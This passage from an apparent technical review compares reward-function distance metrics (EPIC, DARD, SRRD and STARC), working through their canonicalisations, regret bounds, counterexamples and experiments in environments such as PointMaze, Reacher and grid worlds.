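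The exceptions depended on the data. Some candidate rewards with hardly any penalty for large actions had large distances on random data but produced good agents. These agents moved violently for a few steps, then stayed at the target and collected its reward, so training without the penalty lowered their return only slightly. The random policy takes large actions constantly, so on its data the penalty affects the distance far more than it affects the agent's return. This exception disappeared on data from the expert, which mostly makes small movements near the target.

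Other candidates had small distances but poor returns. They gave little reward for approaching the target and a lot for reaching it, so training was slow. Wulfe and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, agents trained on such rewards did well with more training, so the poor returns here reflect too little training rather than a flaw in the distance.

### When neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward

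In PointMaze, DARD did badly. Wulfe and colleagues trained a Regress model there and measured its distance from the ground truth, again in thousandths.

| Version of PointMaze | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 195 | 480 | 14.8 | 34.2 |
| Time step five times longer | 16.3 | 47.5 | 6.34 | 25.4 |

In the original maze, the agent trained on this model returned −8.02, compared with −4.73 for an agent trained on the true reward. That is somewhat worse, but the agent trained on Pref in Reacher failed badly even though Pref's distance on expert data was little more than half this model's 480.

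The formula shows what goes wrong. The true reward in PointMaze depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. Leave the action aside and write r(s) for the reward in state s. The first and third terms then cancel, and DARD's transformed reward is

γ[r(s') − E r(S')].

This is the difference between the reward at s' and the average reward at the other states the agent could have reached. In a maze with short time steps, these states are so close together that the difference is tiny, and small errors in the learned reward can be larger than it. EPIC instead subtracts an average over all the states in the data, which keeps the large differences between distant parts of the maze.

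Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across the maze but only 0.01 among neighbouring places, and the learned reward has random errors of 0.02. The Pearson distance is about 0.01 across the maze but 0.53 among neighbours, although the reward function and its errors are the same. If a longer time step raises the standard deviation among neighbours to 0.05, the distance there falls to 0.19. This is range restriction again, but the metric itself narrows the range, so broader evaluation data would not necessarily help.

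With a longer time step, DARD's distances fell by a factor of 10 to 12, which supports this explanation. Wulfe and colleagues therefore recommend DARD only where at least some neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. It is poorly suited to a smooth reward, such as negative distance from a goal, with many small time steps.

PointMaze is also an unusually easy case for EPIC. Because the true reward does not depend on the next state, the learned models tend not to depend on it either, so an impossible next state does little harm. This probably explains why shuffled data did not change the order of the learned reward functions in Gleave and colleagues' experiment.

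### Errors in the transition model

The main results use the real simulator for Reacher and a simple approximation for Bouncing Balls, in which every ball keeps its velocity. Outside simulations, one would usually have to learn the transition model. Wulfe and colleagues also tested learned models, using networks trained on random rollouts. In Bouncing Balls, switching to the learned model changed the distances by only about 2%.

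In Reacher, the learned model made the candidates look better on expert data. Regress's distance from the ground truth fell from 184 to 143 and Pref's from 251 to 210, so their order stayed the same. The expert keeps the arm's tip near the edge of the zone that earns the target reward, where a small error in the predicted position can change the reward a lot. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, which put the tip clearly outside the zone. Rewards are easier to predict there, so the candidates disagreed less with the ground truth. Videos on the project page show predictions that nearly match the real next states except in some fast movements, so a transition model can look accurate and still shift the distances by about a fifth.

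If two reward functions differ only by shaping and rescaling on all transitions, their distance is zero even with a very bad transition model. Otherwise, a model that predicts impossible states can make reward functions that agree on everything possible look different, and a model that never predicts certain real events can hide a disagreement about them. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model trained on too few collisions to predict any. Two reward functions that disagree only about collisions may then look the same, unless the evaluation data contain collisions. The choice of evaluation data therefore still matters when the transition model is meant to supply transitions missing from the data.

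### Can impossible transitions still change DARD?

Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, object that DARD can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions. In their counterexample, the agent moves around a ring of three states in a fixed order, whatever action it takes. Both reward functions give 0 for these moves. On impossible moves, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Every policy earns 0 under both functions, so they rank all policies equally. Yet with equal weight on all states and actions and γ = 0.9, the DARD distance between them is 0.998, where 1 would mean perfect opposition.

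This result depends on how Skalse and colleagues define DARD. They draw the two states of each evaluated transition independently, so two thirds of the transitions are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues instead evaluate recorded transitions, which on the ring would make all the transformed rewards 0 and the distance undefined.

The objection still holds in a different example, because DARD's last term can include impossible moves even when the data contain only real ones. In this example, an agent can stay where it is or switch between two places, left and right. Two reward functions both give 1 for real moves that end on the right and 0 for real moves that end on the left. For impossible moves, such as choosing to stay on the left but ending up on the right, the first function always gives 0. The second gives 10 if the move starts on the left and 0 if it starts on the right.

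Suppose DARD draws staying and switching equally often, with γ = 0.9. For a recorded move that ends on the right, half the combinations in the last term are impossible moves from the left, which lower the second function's transformed reward by 0.9 × 10 / 2 = 4.5. For a recorded move that ends on the left, the impossible combinations start on the right and leave that reward unchanged.

| Recorded move ends | First function, transformed | Second function, transformed |
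|---|---|---|
| On the right | 0.725 | −3.775 |
| On the left | −0.275 | −0.275 |

The two reward functions agree on every possible transition, but their transformed rewards move in opposite directions, so the DARD distance between them is 1, the maximum. Replacing the 10 with any value above about 2.2 would have the same effect.

Skalse and colleagues also point out that DARD's transformation is not a form of potential shaping, so a reward function and its transformed version may rank policies differently. For example, the second function rewards ending on the right, but its transformed version penalises ending there. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD.

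The practical effect depends on how the reward function behaves just outside its training data. In a large, smooth environment, DARD's impossible transitions are close to real ones, so a network will probably give them roughly reasonable values. The modest gap between Regress and Regress OOD in Reacher is consistent with this. In an environment with only a few states, there may be no similar real transitions to learn from. Skalse and colleagues propose an alternative family of metrics, STARC, which ignores impossible transitions.

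### Will the dynamics change?

Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions on purpose, because a move that is impossible in the training environment may become possible where the agent is deployed. In PointMaze, for example, the agent can cross the wall's old position only in the test maze. EPIC's averages can include such moves, but DARD's largely leave them out if the transition model describes the training maze. DARD could then fail to detect differences in how reward functions score those moves.

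EPIC's large distance for Regress in Bouncing Balls is correct in the sense that Regress and the true reward disagree about teleporting balls. Wulfe and colleagues accept that one could justifiably call two such functions different. But the distance predicts the agent's return poorly because no plausible change to the task would let the balls teleport.

EPIC's protection against changed dynamics is also weaker than it may seem. If the evaluation data are rollouts, impossible transitions affect the distance only through the averages, where each has very little weight. Errors on thousands of absurd moves could therefore dominate the distance, while a disagreement about a few moves through a wall in the old environment barely changes it. Rollouts from the old environment may also lack the coverage that the regret bound requires in the new one.

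DARD therefore seems the better choice for a learned reward function when the dynamics will stay roughly the same and neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. If the dynamics will change in a known way, one can use a transition model of the new environment and add evaluation data from it. If nobody knows how they will change, a large EPIC distance is worth investigating even when DARD's is small, because an agent in the new environment may be trained on rewards that the learned function extrapolated to transitions that used to be impossible.

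## Small samples: comparing rewards when most transitions are missing

EPIC and DARD both need rewards for transitions that no rollout contains. Sometimes there is no reward function to query, only a log of transitions and their rewards, such as hospital records. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* deals with this case. It treats the reward of every transition outside the log as undefined and proposes the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD).

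### How much a sample leaves out

A 20 by 20 grid with four actions has 400 × 4 × 400 = 640,000 triples of state, action and next state. An agent that moves one cell at a time can produce at most 1,600 of them, or 0.25%, however many rollouts it runs.

Now suppose that one step in ten takes the agent to a random cell, whatever action it chose. Any cell can now follow any other, so the coverage distribution includes every move a policy could make. But each time the agent takes a particular action in a particular cell, the chance of a random jump to any one other cell is only 1 in 4,000. A rollout of 200 steps contains at most 200 triples, or 0.03% of the total. A distance computed from a log therefore uses only a sample from the distribution that the regret bounds depend on.

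### Why the shaping no longer cancels

Shaping subtracts the potential Φ(s) from the reward for every transition out of a state s. EPIC cancels this term by subtracting the average reward for transitions out of s. When rewards are missing, there are two ways to compute this average, and both leave some of the shaping in place.

EPIC's usual estimate divides by the number of state-action pairs sampled, even if the log has no reward for most of them. If the log contains only a quarter of the transitions from s, the average therefore recovers only a quarter of Φ(s).

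The alternative is to divide by the number of rewards found. Φ(s) then cancels completely, but each average also contains the potentials of the next states. With complete data this does no harm, because every average runs over the same next states and the correlation ignores the resulting constant. With incomplete data, different states have different recorded next states, which leaves

γ² × (average potential after s') − γ × (average potential after s).

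A made-up example shows how large this residue can be. An agent moves along a row of places, going left and right equally often. The potential rises by 10 per place, γ is 0.9, and the log contains every possible step. Away from the ends of the row, the average potential of a place's two neighbors equals the place's own potential. The residue is therefore 0.9 × (γΦ(s') − Φ(s)), so 90% of the shaping remains. For the step from place 2, with potential 20, to place 3, with potential 30, the shaping is 7 and the residue is 6.3.

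DARD's last term is meant to cancel the potentials of the next states, but it uses some impossible moves, such as one from place 1 to place 4 in this example. No log can contain the rewards for those moves.

The researchers measured the effect on EPIC with eight states, one action and a true reward of 1 everywhere. They added shaping from random potentials with magnitudes up to 20, using γ = 0.5, and computed the canonical reward of one transition 1,000 times, which should give the same value each time. The standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. If the potentials were spread evenly over their range, the shaping had a standard deviation of about 12.9, so more than half of that variation remained in the sparsest sample. The canonical rewards from DARD and SRRD varied less.

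### SRRD's eight terms

SRRD keeps the Pearson distance and extends the canonicalisation to

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

A is a random action, and each numbered S is a set of states.

- S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₅ the states that follow S₁.
- S₂ contains the states that follow s, except terminal ones, and S₆ the states that follow S₂.
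- S₃ contains every state from which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ the states that follow S₃.

The table shows the shaping that each term brings in. Φ of a set means the average potential of its states.

| Term | Shaping it brings in | What it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | |
| γR(s', A, S₁) | γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(s') | The potential of s' |
| −R(s, A, S₂) | Φ(s) − γΦ(S₂) | The potential of s |
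| −γR(S₃, A, S₄) | γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) | Nothing (it is the same for every transition) |
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁) | The potential of S₁ |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₂) − γ²Φ(S₆) | The potential of S₂ |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γ²Φ(S₆) − γΦ(S₃) | The potentials of S₃ and S₆ |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₄) − γ³Φ(S₅) | The potentials of S₄ and S₅ |

The first six terms mostly use moves that the agent makes, so a log is likely to contain many of them. The last two pair states from across the sample with states in S₅ or S₆, and most of those moves will be missing. The sets guarantee some overlap, since any recorded move from S₂ to S₆ is also a move from S₃ to S₆, and any recorded move from S₁ to S₅ is also a move from S₄ to S₅.

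In the worst case, each method's hard-to-find moves are all missing. Ignoring constants, this much shaping then remains.

| Method | Residue |
|---|---|
| EPIC | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| DARD | γ²Φ(states after s') − γΦ(states after s) |
| SRRD | γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₆) |

DARD's residue is the original shaping moved one step into the future and discounted once, while SRRD's is moved two steps and discounted twice. The paper derives longer formulas that continue the pattern, but they soon require too much computation.

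SRRD can therefore reduce the residue in two ways. First, the discount multiplies the residue by γ², which is 0.49 for the γ of 0.7 in the paper's main experiments but 0.98 for a γ of 0.99. Second, SRRD usually averages over more states, because S₅ and S₆ are usually larger than the sets in DARD's residue. This averaging helps if neighbouring states have unrelated potentials, because averages over many states are then nearly equal everywhere and the residue varies little between transitions. It hardly helps if the potential changes smoothly, because the average over a neighbourhood is then close to the potential at its centre.

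The row of places has a smooth potential. At any place, the original shaping differs by 18 between a step right and a step left. Averaging over the rewards found leaves a difference of 16.2 after EPIC's canonicalisation and 11.4 after DARD's. The difference is also 16.2 after SRRD's, because the shaping in its last four terms sums to zero. This case matters in practice because designers usually choose smooth potentials, such as one that rises steadily towards a goal.

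The extra terms also take more computation. With a batch of 100 transitions and 100 state-action pairs for the averages, EPIC needs about 10,000 reward lookups, while DARD and SRRD need up to about a million. With the batches of 32,768 that Gleave and colleagues used, EPIC needs about a billion and the other two need up to 35 trillion.

### What the proofs establish

Given the full reward function, SRRD removes shaping exactly. Its sample-based version does so only if the log contains every combination of states and actions that each average uses. An agent that moves one cell at a time can't produce such a log, so the guarantee fails in the conditions SRRD is meant for. When the log contains every state-action-state triple, EPIC, DARD and SRRD give identical canonical rewards.

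For the cases in between, the paper proves upper bounds on the relative shaping error, which is the leftover shaping divided by an upper limit on the size of the canonical reward. The error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. These bounds assume that both samples contain the same transitions and that hardly any of the moves an agent really makes are missing.

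This ordering is weaker evidence for SRRD than it looks. The proof limits the leftover shaping to 2M for all three methods, and only the denominators differ. These are 2Z, 3Z and 6Z because two, three and six reward terms remain in the formulas in the worst case. More terms raise the upper limit on the canonical rewards but don't necessarily make those rewards larger, since many of the terms are averages subtracted from one another. The researchers acknowledge that the order may not hold in practice.

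They also prove a regret bound, 32K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), which is twice EPIC's because the canonical reward has eight terms instead of four. The proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, and the bound is guaranteed only for the exact distance, not for an estimate from a sparse log.

### Recognising shaped copies

The main experiment tests whether each measure correctly gives a distance of 0 between two versions of the same reward function. It uses a 20-by-20 grid world and a grid version of Bouncing Balls. In each trial, the researchers generated a reward function and a shaped copy, with shaping between one and five times the size of the reward. They sampled transitions separately for each function, using an agent that acts uniformly at random, and compared the functions on the transitions that both samples contained. They ran 200 trials at each of 23 sample sizes, from 1 to 2,000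 rollouts.

When one step in ten was a random jump, SRRD needed the least data for its distances to approach 0. DARD usually came next, then EPIC, and both improved as the samples grew. Without jumps, SRRD was clearly the most accurate, and EPIC did hardly better than a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation. Averaging over the rewards found in the sample made all three methods more accurate on sparse samples but didn't change their order.

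Another remedy is to predict the missing rewards with a regression fitted to the recorded ones. This improved all three measures when the rewards were polynomials of the agent's position and action, but made them worse for random or sinusoidal rewards, which the regression could not predict.

The experiment favours SRRD in that some of the potentials were random numbers with no relation between neighbouring cells, the case where averaging helps most. It also includes only pairs whose correct distance is 0, so a useless measure that always gave 0 would have scored best.

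A further test partly answers the second objection. When the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, SRRD's distances rose until they were about as large as the plain Pearson distances. The researchers interpret this as a limit of canonicalisation, but by then the two samples really differed, so a large distance was correct.

### Telling agents apart

In a second experiment, the measures must also separate rewards that belong to different agents. The researchers collected trajectories from several kinds of agent, computed rewards for each set of trajectories and used a k-nearest-neighbours classifier to predict which kind of agent each set came from. The classifier finds the closest rewards and picks the most common label among them.

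The seven domains were the two grids, a drone battle, StarCraft II, human play of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, robot-arm demonstrations and the hospital records of 409 patients. The rewards were either written by hand or inferred from the trajectories by one of three methods: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Maxent), AIRL, or PTIRL, which looks for rewards that score an agent's own trajectories above those of other agents. The table shows the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven domains.

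| Rewards | Plain Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 63.9 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 70.9 |
| Maxent | 63.9 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| AIRL | 71.3 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| PTIRL | 69.9 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 76.0 |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type. In the other five, it trailed by at most 1.1 points. Its largest lead was with PTIRL rewards in the drone battle, where it scored 78.3%, compared with 65.1% for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC. It was significantly better than EPIC in 22 combinations and than DARD in 24. The significance tests treat the 200 repeats as independent. But in domains with a fixed dataset, such as the hospital records, the repeats reuse the same trajectories, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

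The results for hand-written rewards are strange if one thinks of SRRD as a distance between reward functions. In five of the seven domains, the same rule rewards every agent. In StarCraft II it is the game's own score, and in the hospital records it is positive if the patient survives and −5 if the patient dies. Apart from any added shaping, the agents' reward functions are identical, so a distance that depended only on the reward functions would be 0 for every pair and the classifier could only guess. With SRRD it was right between 59% and 82% of the time in these domains. (In the hospital records, always guessing the largest group of patients would be right 46% of the time.)

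The classifier presumably uses information about which transitions each agent made, since these determine the averages in the canonical reward. This information helps to recognise agents, but it introduces error when comparing reward functions, because the behaviour policy affects the distance even when the reward does not change.

### Does the behaviour policy still matter?

The main experiment used only a uniformly random policy, so it can't show how the distances change with the agent's behaviour. A separate test on a 15-by-15 grid varied the policy. It used a reward function learned with AIRL from an agent that mostly moves right and down, along the diagonal. Pairs of shaped samples were drawn from this one reward function with four policies, and the test was repeated 100 times. The table gives the results for samples of 100 trajectories.

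| Policy that produced the data | Share of possible transitions in the sample | SRRD distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 43.4% | 0.60 |
| Diagonal | 74.6% | 0.56 |
| Mostly near the top | 14.3% | 0.63 |
| Mostly near the left | 13.0% | 0.62 |

With 50 trajectories, the distances varied little across very different policies, from 0.57 to 0.64. They should all be 0, because the two samples always come from equivalent reward functions. A distance of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28. EPIC and DARD did worse, with distances between 0.63 and 0.70, close to the 0.71 that means no linear relation.

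The benchmark is 0.58, which is SRRD's distance when the samples contain every possible transition. Most of that distance is therefore residual shaping. Collecting more rollouts would not remove the residual shaping, because the missing rewards belong to moves that the agent cannot make.

The evidence supports the claim that SRRD removes more shaping than EPIC or DARD from sparse samples, at least for the kinds of shaping tested. It does not show that SRRD ranks candidate reward functions in the same order regardless of which policy supplies the data. The test of the four policies used only one reward function, so it could not produce a ranking, and the classification experiment did not compare candidates with a ground truth.

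Residual shaping could easily change a ranking. On this grid, a harmless shaped copy of the true reward would have a distance of about 0.6, so it would rank behind a faulty but unshaped candidate at 0.4. Someone who has only a log can check for this by adding shaping of a plausible size to the reference rewards and measuring how far the shaped copies are from the originals. If that distance is 0.6, a candidate at 0.6 may differ from the reference only by harmless shaping.

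## STARC metrics: using the environment's dynamics to bound regret

EPIC, DARD and SRRD usually compare reward functions on a sample of some agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues (2023, published 2024) instead use the environment's dynamics, which they assume are known. The worst-case regret is the most true return an agent could lose by switching from one policy to another that the candidate reward function rates at least as highly. Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics are distances that stay within constant factors of this regret divided by the range of available returns.

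### Changes that no policy can exploit

Suppose the fruit robot can buy a sealed box, which contains apricots a quarter of the time and plums otherwise. One reward function gives 10 for apricots and 4 for plums, and another gives 7 and 5. Both average 5.5 per box. The robot can't influence what is inside, so switching between the two reward functions doesn't change how policies compare.

This kind of change is called S'-redistribution. Two reward functions differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

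E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')],

where the environment's dynamics determine the next state S'. If every action has a single certain outcome, S'-redistribution can change the reward of any impossible transition and of no possible one.

In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive rescaling turns one into the other. EPIC does not remove differences due to S'-redistribution, because a redistribution that preserves the order of policies under one set of dynamics can change it under another.

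### The three steps

A STARC metric takes three steps.

1. Canonicalise both reward functions. The transformation must be linear, may change a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and must give two functions the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways.
2. Divide each result by its norm, a measure of its size, such as the square root of the sum of its squares (the L2 norm). A result of zero everywhere stays as it is.
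3. Measure the distance between the two results, with a norm or with any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

Skalse and colleagues call their most practical canonicalisation Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')].

V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under R when an agent follows a fixed policy. The policy can be any policy, as long as it is the same for all the reward functions. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two V terms cancel the shaping. The average over S' removes S'-redistribution, and because it covers only possible next states, impossible transitions have no effect.

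Suppose the agent from the DARD example, which can stay where it is or switch between two places, left and right, starts on the left, and γ is 0.9. The true reward, Right, gives 1 for every move that ends on the right and 0 otherwise. A random policy ends half its moves on the right, so V is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 in both places. The canonical reward for switching to the right is then 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5.

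The table also includes a copy of Right with a potential of 10 on the right and a candidate called Stay-right, which rewards only staying on the right.

| Move | Right | Shaped copy | Canonical, both | Stay-right | Canonical, Stay-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Switch to right | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Stay right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Switch to left | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.725 |

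The L2 norm over the four moves is 1 for Right and 1.07 for Stay-right. Dividing each by its norm gives a distance of 0.48 between them, on a scale where complete opposites are 2 apart.

Right and Stay-right have the same best policy, which is to go right and stay there, so an agent optimised for Stay-right has zero regret under Right. The distance is positive because the two reward functions disagree about other policies. An agent that always switches gets a return of 5.26 under Right and 0 under Stay-right, while an agent that always stays on the left gets 0 under both. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore doesn't lower the return under Stay-right, but it loses 5.26 out of a possible 10 under Right. This loss matters if training may stop early, but much less if the agent will reach the best policy.

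### Upper and lower bounds

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under R₁, and let range₁ be the difference between the best and worst returns under R₁. For any STARC metric d there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂).

There is also a positive constant L such that at least one pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂).

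U and L depend on the environment and the metric, but not on the reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if it has the upper bound and complete if it has the lower bound. When a distance has both, it is small if and only if the worst-case regret is small. It is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

The proof of the upper bound resembles EPIC's, but it bounds the gap between the standardised rewards on every transition, so it needs no coverage constant.

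The lower bound has a geometric proof. A policy's return is the sum, over all transitions, of the reward for each transition times the policy's discounted visits to it. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of visit frequencies. If R₁ and R₂ point in different directions, some changes to the visit frequencies lower the return under R₁ without changing the return under R₂. Skalse and colleagues show that there are always two policies that differ in this way, and that the loss in return under R₁ grows with the angle between the directions.

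Two distances d₁ and d₂ are bilipschitz equivalent if there are positive constants ℓ and u such that

ℓ × d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ u × d₁

for every pair of reward functions. Distances in miles and kilometres are a simple case, where ℓ and u are equal. All STARC metrics for the same environment are bilipschitz equivalent, and so is any other pseudometric that has both bounds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats the conclusion that nobody should expect to improve on STARC metrics significantly.

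That conclusion holds only up to constant factors, which can be large. Suppose a machine has 10,000 buttons, half with a reward of 1 and half with a reward of −1. A candidate reward function is right about all of them except one bad button, which it rates at 1.01. An agent optimizing the candidate presses that button and loses the entire range of reward, but the candidate's L2 distance from the true reward is only about 0.02. The upper bound still holds, but its constant U must be at least 50. The proofs show that suitable constants exist without giving useful values for them, so a team can't turn a measured STARC distance into a limit on regret without further work.

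### Why EPIC has neither bound

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete, but they also extend its existing regret bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies. The results are compatible because EPIC's bound is proportional to ‖R‖, the size of the reward function, while soundness requires a bound proportional to the range of returns. A reward function can be very large on transitions that never happen while the range of returns stays small.

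In the two-place example, let Left be the opposite of Right, giving 1 for every real move that ends on the left and 0 for the other real moves. Let both functions give 1,000 for every impossible move that starts on the left, such as choosing to stay there but ending up on the right. With equal weight on all eight combinations of state, action and next state, the EPIC distance between Left and Right is 0.0008. But an agent optimised for Left stays on the left and gets a return of 0 under Right, when it could have got 10. EPIC's bound is correct, but it only limits the loss to about 500. The VAL distance between the two functions is 2, the maximum.

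Impossible transitions make a distance falsely small only if the two reward functions share large values on them. A hand-written reward and a learned one are unlikely to agree about such transitions, so I don't expect this to happen often.

Chance events outside the agent's control are a more realistic cause. If a delivery robot's reward depends mostly on the weather, two reward functions that agree about the weather can have a small EPIC distance even if they disagree about everything the robot controls.

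The counterexample to completeness uses two reward functions that are nonzero for only one state-action pair. The first gives 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.1 if it moves, while the second gives 0.1 if it stays and 1 if it moves. Whatever the dynamics, both functions give that action a positive expected reward in that state, so both rank policies by how often they take it there. Yet with two states, two actions, equal weights and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance between the functions is 0.70, close to the value for rewards with no linear relation.

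Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance can have a lower bound in every environment. STARC's lower bound is consistent with this argument because a STARC distance changes with the environment. In an environment where each reward function gives every policy the same return, both canonical rewards are zero, and so is the distance.

### Separate distributions for averaging and correlating

Skalse and colleagues warn that some of EPIC's theoretical results no longer hold when its averages and its correlation use different distributions. They identify one such result, that EPIC equals half the weighted L2 distance between the rescaled canonical rewards. This result requires the canonical rewards to average zero on the coverage distribution, which is guaranteed if that distribution draws the state, action and next state independently, from the same distributions as the averages.

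Subtracting the mean on the coverage data restores the identity, but the last step in the proof of the regret bound is still a problem. That step bounds the size of the canonical reward by 4‖R‖, and if ‖R‖ is measured only on the coverage data, it can leave out large rewards that enter the canonical reward through the averages.

In the two-place example, suppose the correlation uses only the four real moves, while the averages still use all eight combinations. The EPIC distance between Right and Left, with the shared values of 1,000, is then 0.0011. With K = 4 and ‖R‖ = 0.71 on the real moves, the formula limits regret to 0.5, but the actual regret is 10. Measuring ‖R‖ over all eight combinations raises the limit to about 350, which is correct but uninformative.

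Rollouts normally create this mismatch, even if the state and action distributions come from the same rollouts, because the next state in a real transition depends on the current one. Gleave and colleagues' three-by-three grid has it too, since its averages use all combinations but its correlation uses only real transitions. EPIC still removes shaping in these cases, but anyone who calculates the regret bound from rollouts should check how large the rewards are on the recombined transitions.

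### Three STARC metrics, three rankings

STARC's definition requires no behavioural data, but it does not specify the norm, the final metric or the policy used to compute V. These choices can reintroduce the full effect of the data.

The four-button example has only one state, so VAL subtracts the average reward under the chosen policy from each button's reward. If that policy is the one that produced the data, and the L2 norm is weighted by how often it presses each button, then the norm of the resulting reward is the standard deviation of the original reward on the data. The STARC distance is then twice the EPIC distance. Every button occurs in all three datasets, so each dataset gives a valid STARC metric, and the three metrics rank X, Y and Z in the same three different ways as EPIC.

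These metrics are bilipschitz equivalent, but that guarantees they order two candidates the same way only when one is much farther away than the other. From the random data to the expert data, X's distance grows by a factor of 2.7 and Z's halves. The ratio u/ℓ is therefore at least 5.5, and the order of two distances is guaranteed only when one is more than u/ℓ times the other. If the expert pressed c and d even less often, u/ℓ could grow without limit.

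The worst-case regret of the three candidates gives another order than the regret of their optimised agents.

| Candidate | Regret of its own agent | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1.67 |
| Y | 0 | 2.33 |
| Z | 3 | 3 |

Y does badly in the worst case because it overrates d. Pressing a two thirds of the time and c one third earns 2.33 on average, while always pressing d earns nothing, yet Y scores both policies at 2. Distances measured on the random data, which weight all buttons equally, rank the reward functions in the same order as worst-case regret. Y is still the better choice for training an agent until it is optimal. The datasets therefore give different rankings partly because those rankings reflect different kinds of regret.

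*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses one STARC metric with L2 normalisation as its standard. Sharing a standard metric makes distances comparable between studies, but it doesn't determine which metric best ranks a given set of candidate reward functions.

### Correlation with regret in random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures, including regret itself, in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They combined several canonicalisations with different norms for the second and third steps. The norms included L2, L1 (the sum of absolute values) and L∞ (the largest absolute value). They also used versions that weight each transition by its probability given the state and action.

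For each measure, the STARC paper calculates the correlation between distance and regret across 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Regret here is the loss under one reward function from following a policy that is optimal for the other, scaled by the range of returns and averaged over both directions. It therefore covers only optimal policies, rather than the worst case over all pairs of policies.

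The table gives these correlations. The first four numeric columns use the same norm for both steps, and the last two give the extremes over all combinations that include normalisation. VALPotential subtracts and adds V as VAL does, but does not average over next states.

| Canonicalisation | L2 | L1 | Weighted L2 | Weighted L1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.615 | 0.598 | −0.048 | 0.633 |
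| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.052 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.095 | 0.861 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.867 | −0.044 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 | 0.873 |

VAL is the only one of these canonicalisations that gives a STARC metric. It did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Its advantage is clearest when comparing each measure's lowest value, because a poor choice of norms can ruin the other measures. The worst combinations normalise with a weighted norm and then measure with an unweighted one, so impossible transitions affect the distance but not the normalisation.

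The advantage is smaller among the best measures. Weighting the L2 norms by the dynamics closes more than half of the gap between EPIC and VAL, and VALPotential has the highest correlation, 0.876. Eight of the ten best measures use VAL, but they give only two different results, each appearing four times. This is because VAL's values do not depend on the next state, so weighting an L1 or L2 norm changes only its scale. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* describes VAL's correlation with regret as only marginally tighter than that of EPIC and DARD.

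The random environments also favour VAL. About 84% of their transitions are practically impossible, yet the random rewards for these transitions are generally as large as for the others. EPIC would average over less noise with a hand-written reward function, or with a learned one that extrapolates smoothly.

The experiment does not test rankings of similar candidates either. Most random reward functions are nearly unrelated, so the researchers moved from one function to another in 16 steps and compared each step with the start. Both distance and regret tend to grow along such a line, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The weights came from the dynamics rather than a policy's behaviour, and V always came from the uniformly random policy, so the correlations also don't show the effect of switching from random to expert data.

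### Sampling brings a distribution back

STARC distances can be calculated exactly in small environments. In large or continuous ones, Skalse and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate V for a fixed policy, then replacing the sums in the norms with averages over sampled transitions. They tried this in Reacher, using VAL with the L2 norm and a uniformly random policy. They drew states and actions uniformly and used the simulator to find each next state.

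| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second, less important target added | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

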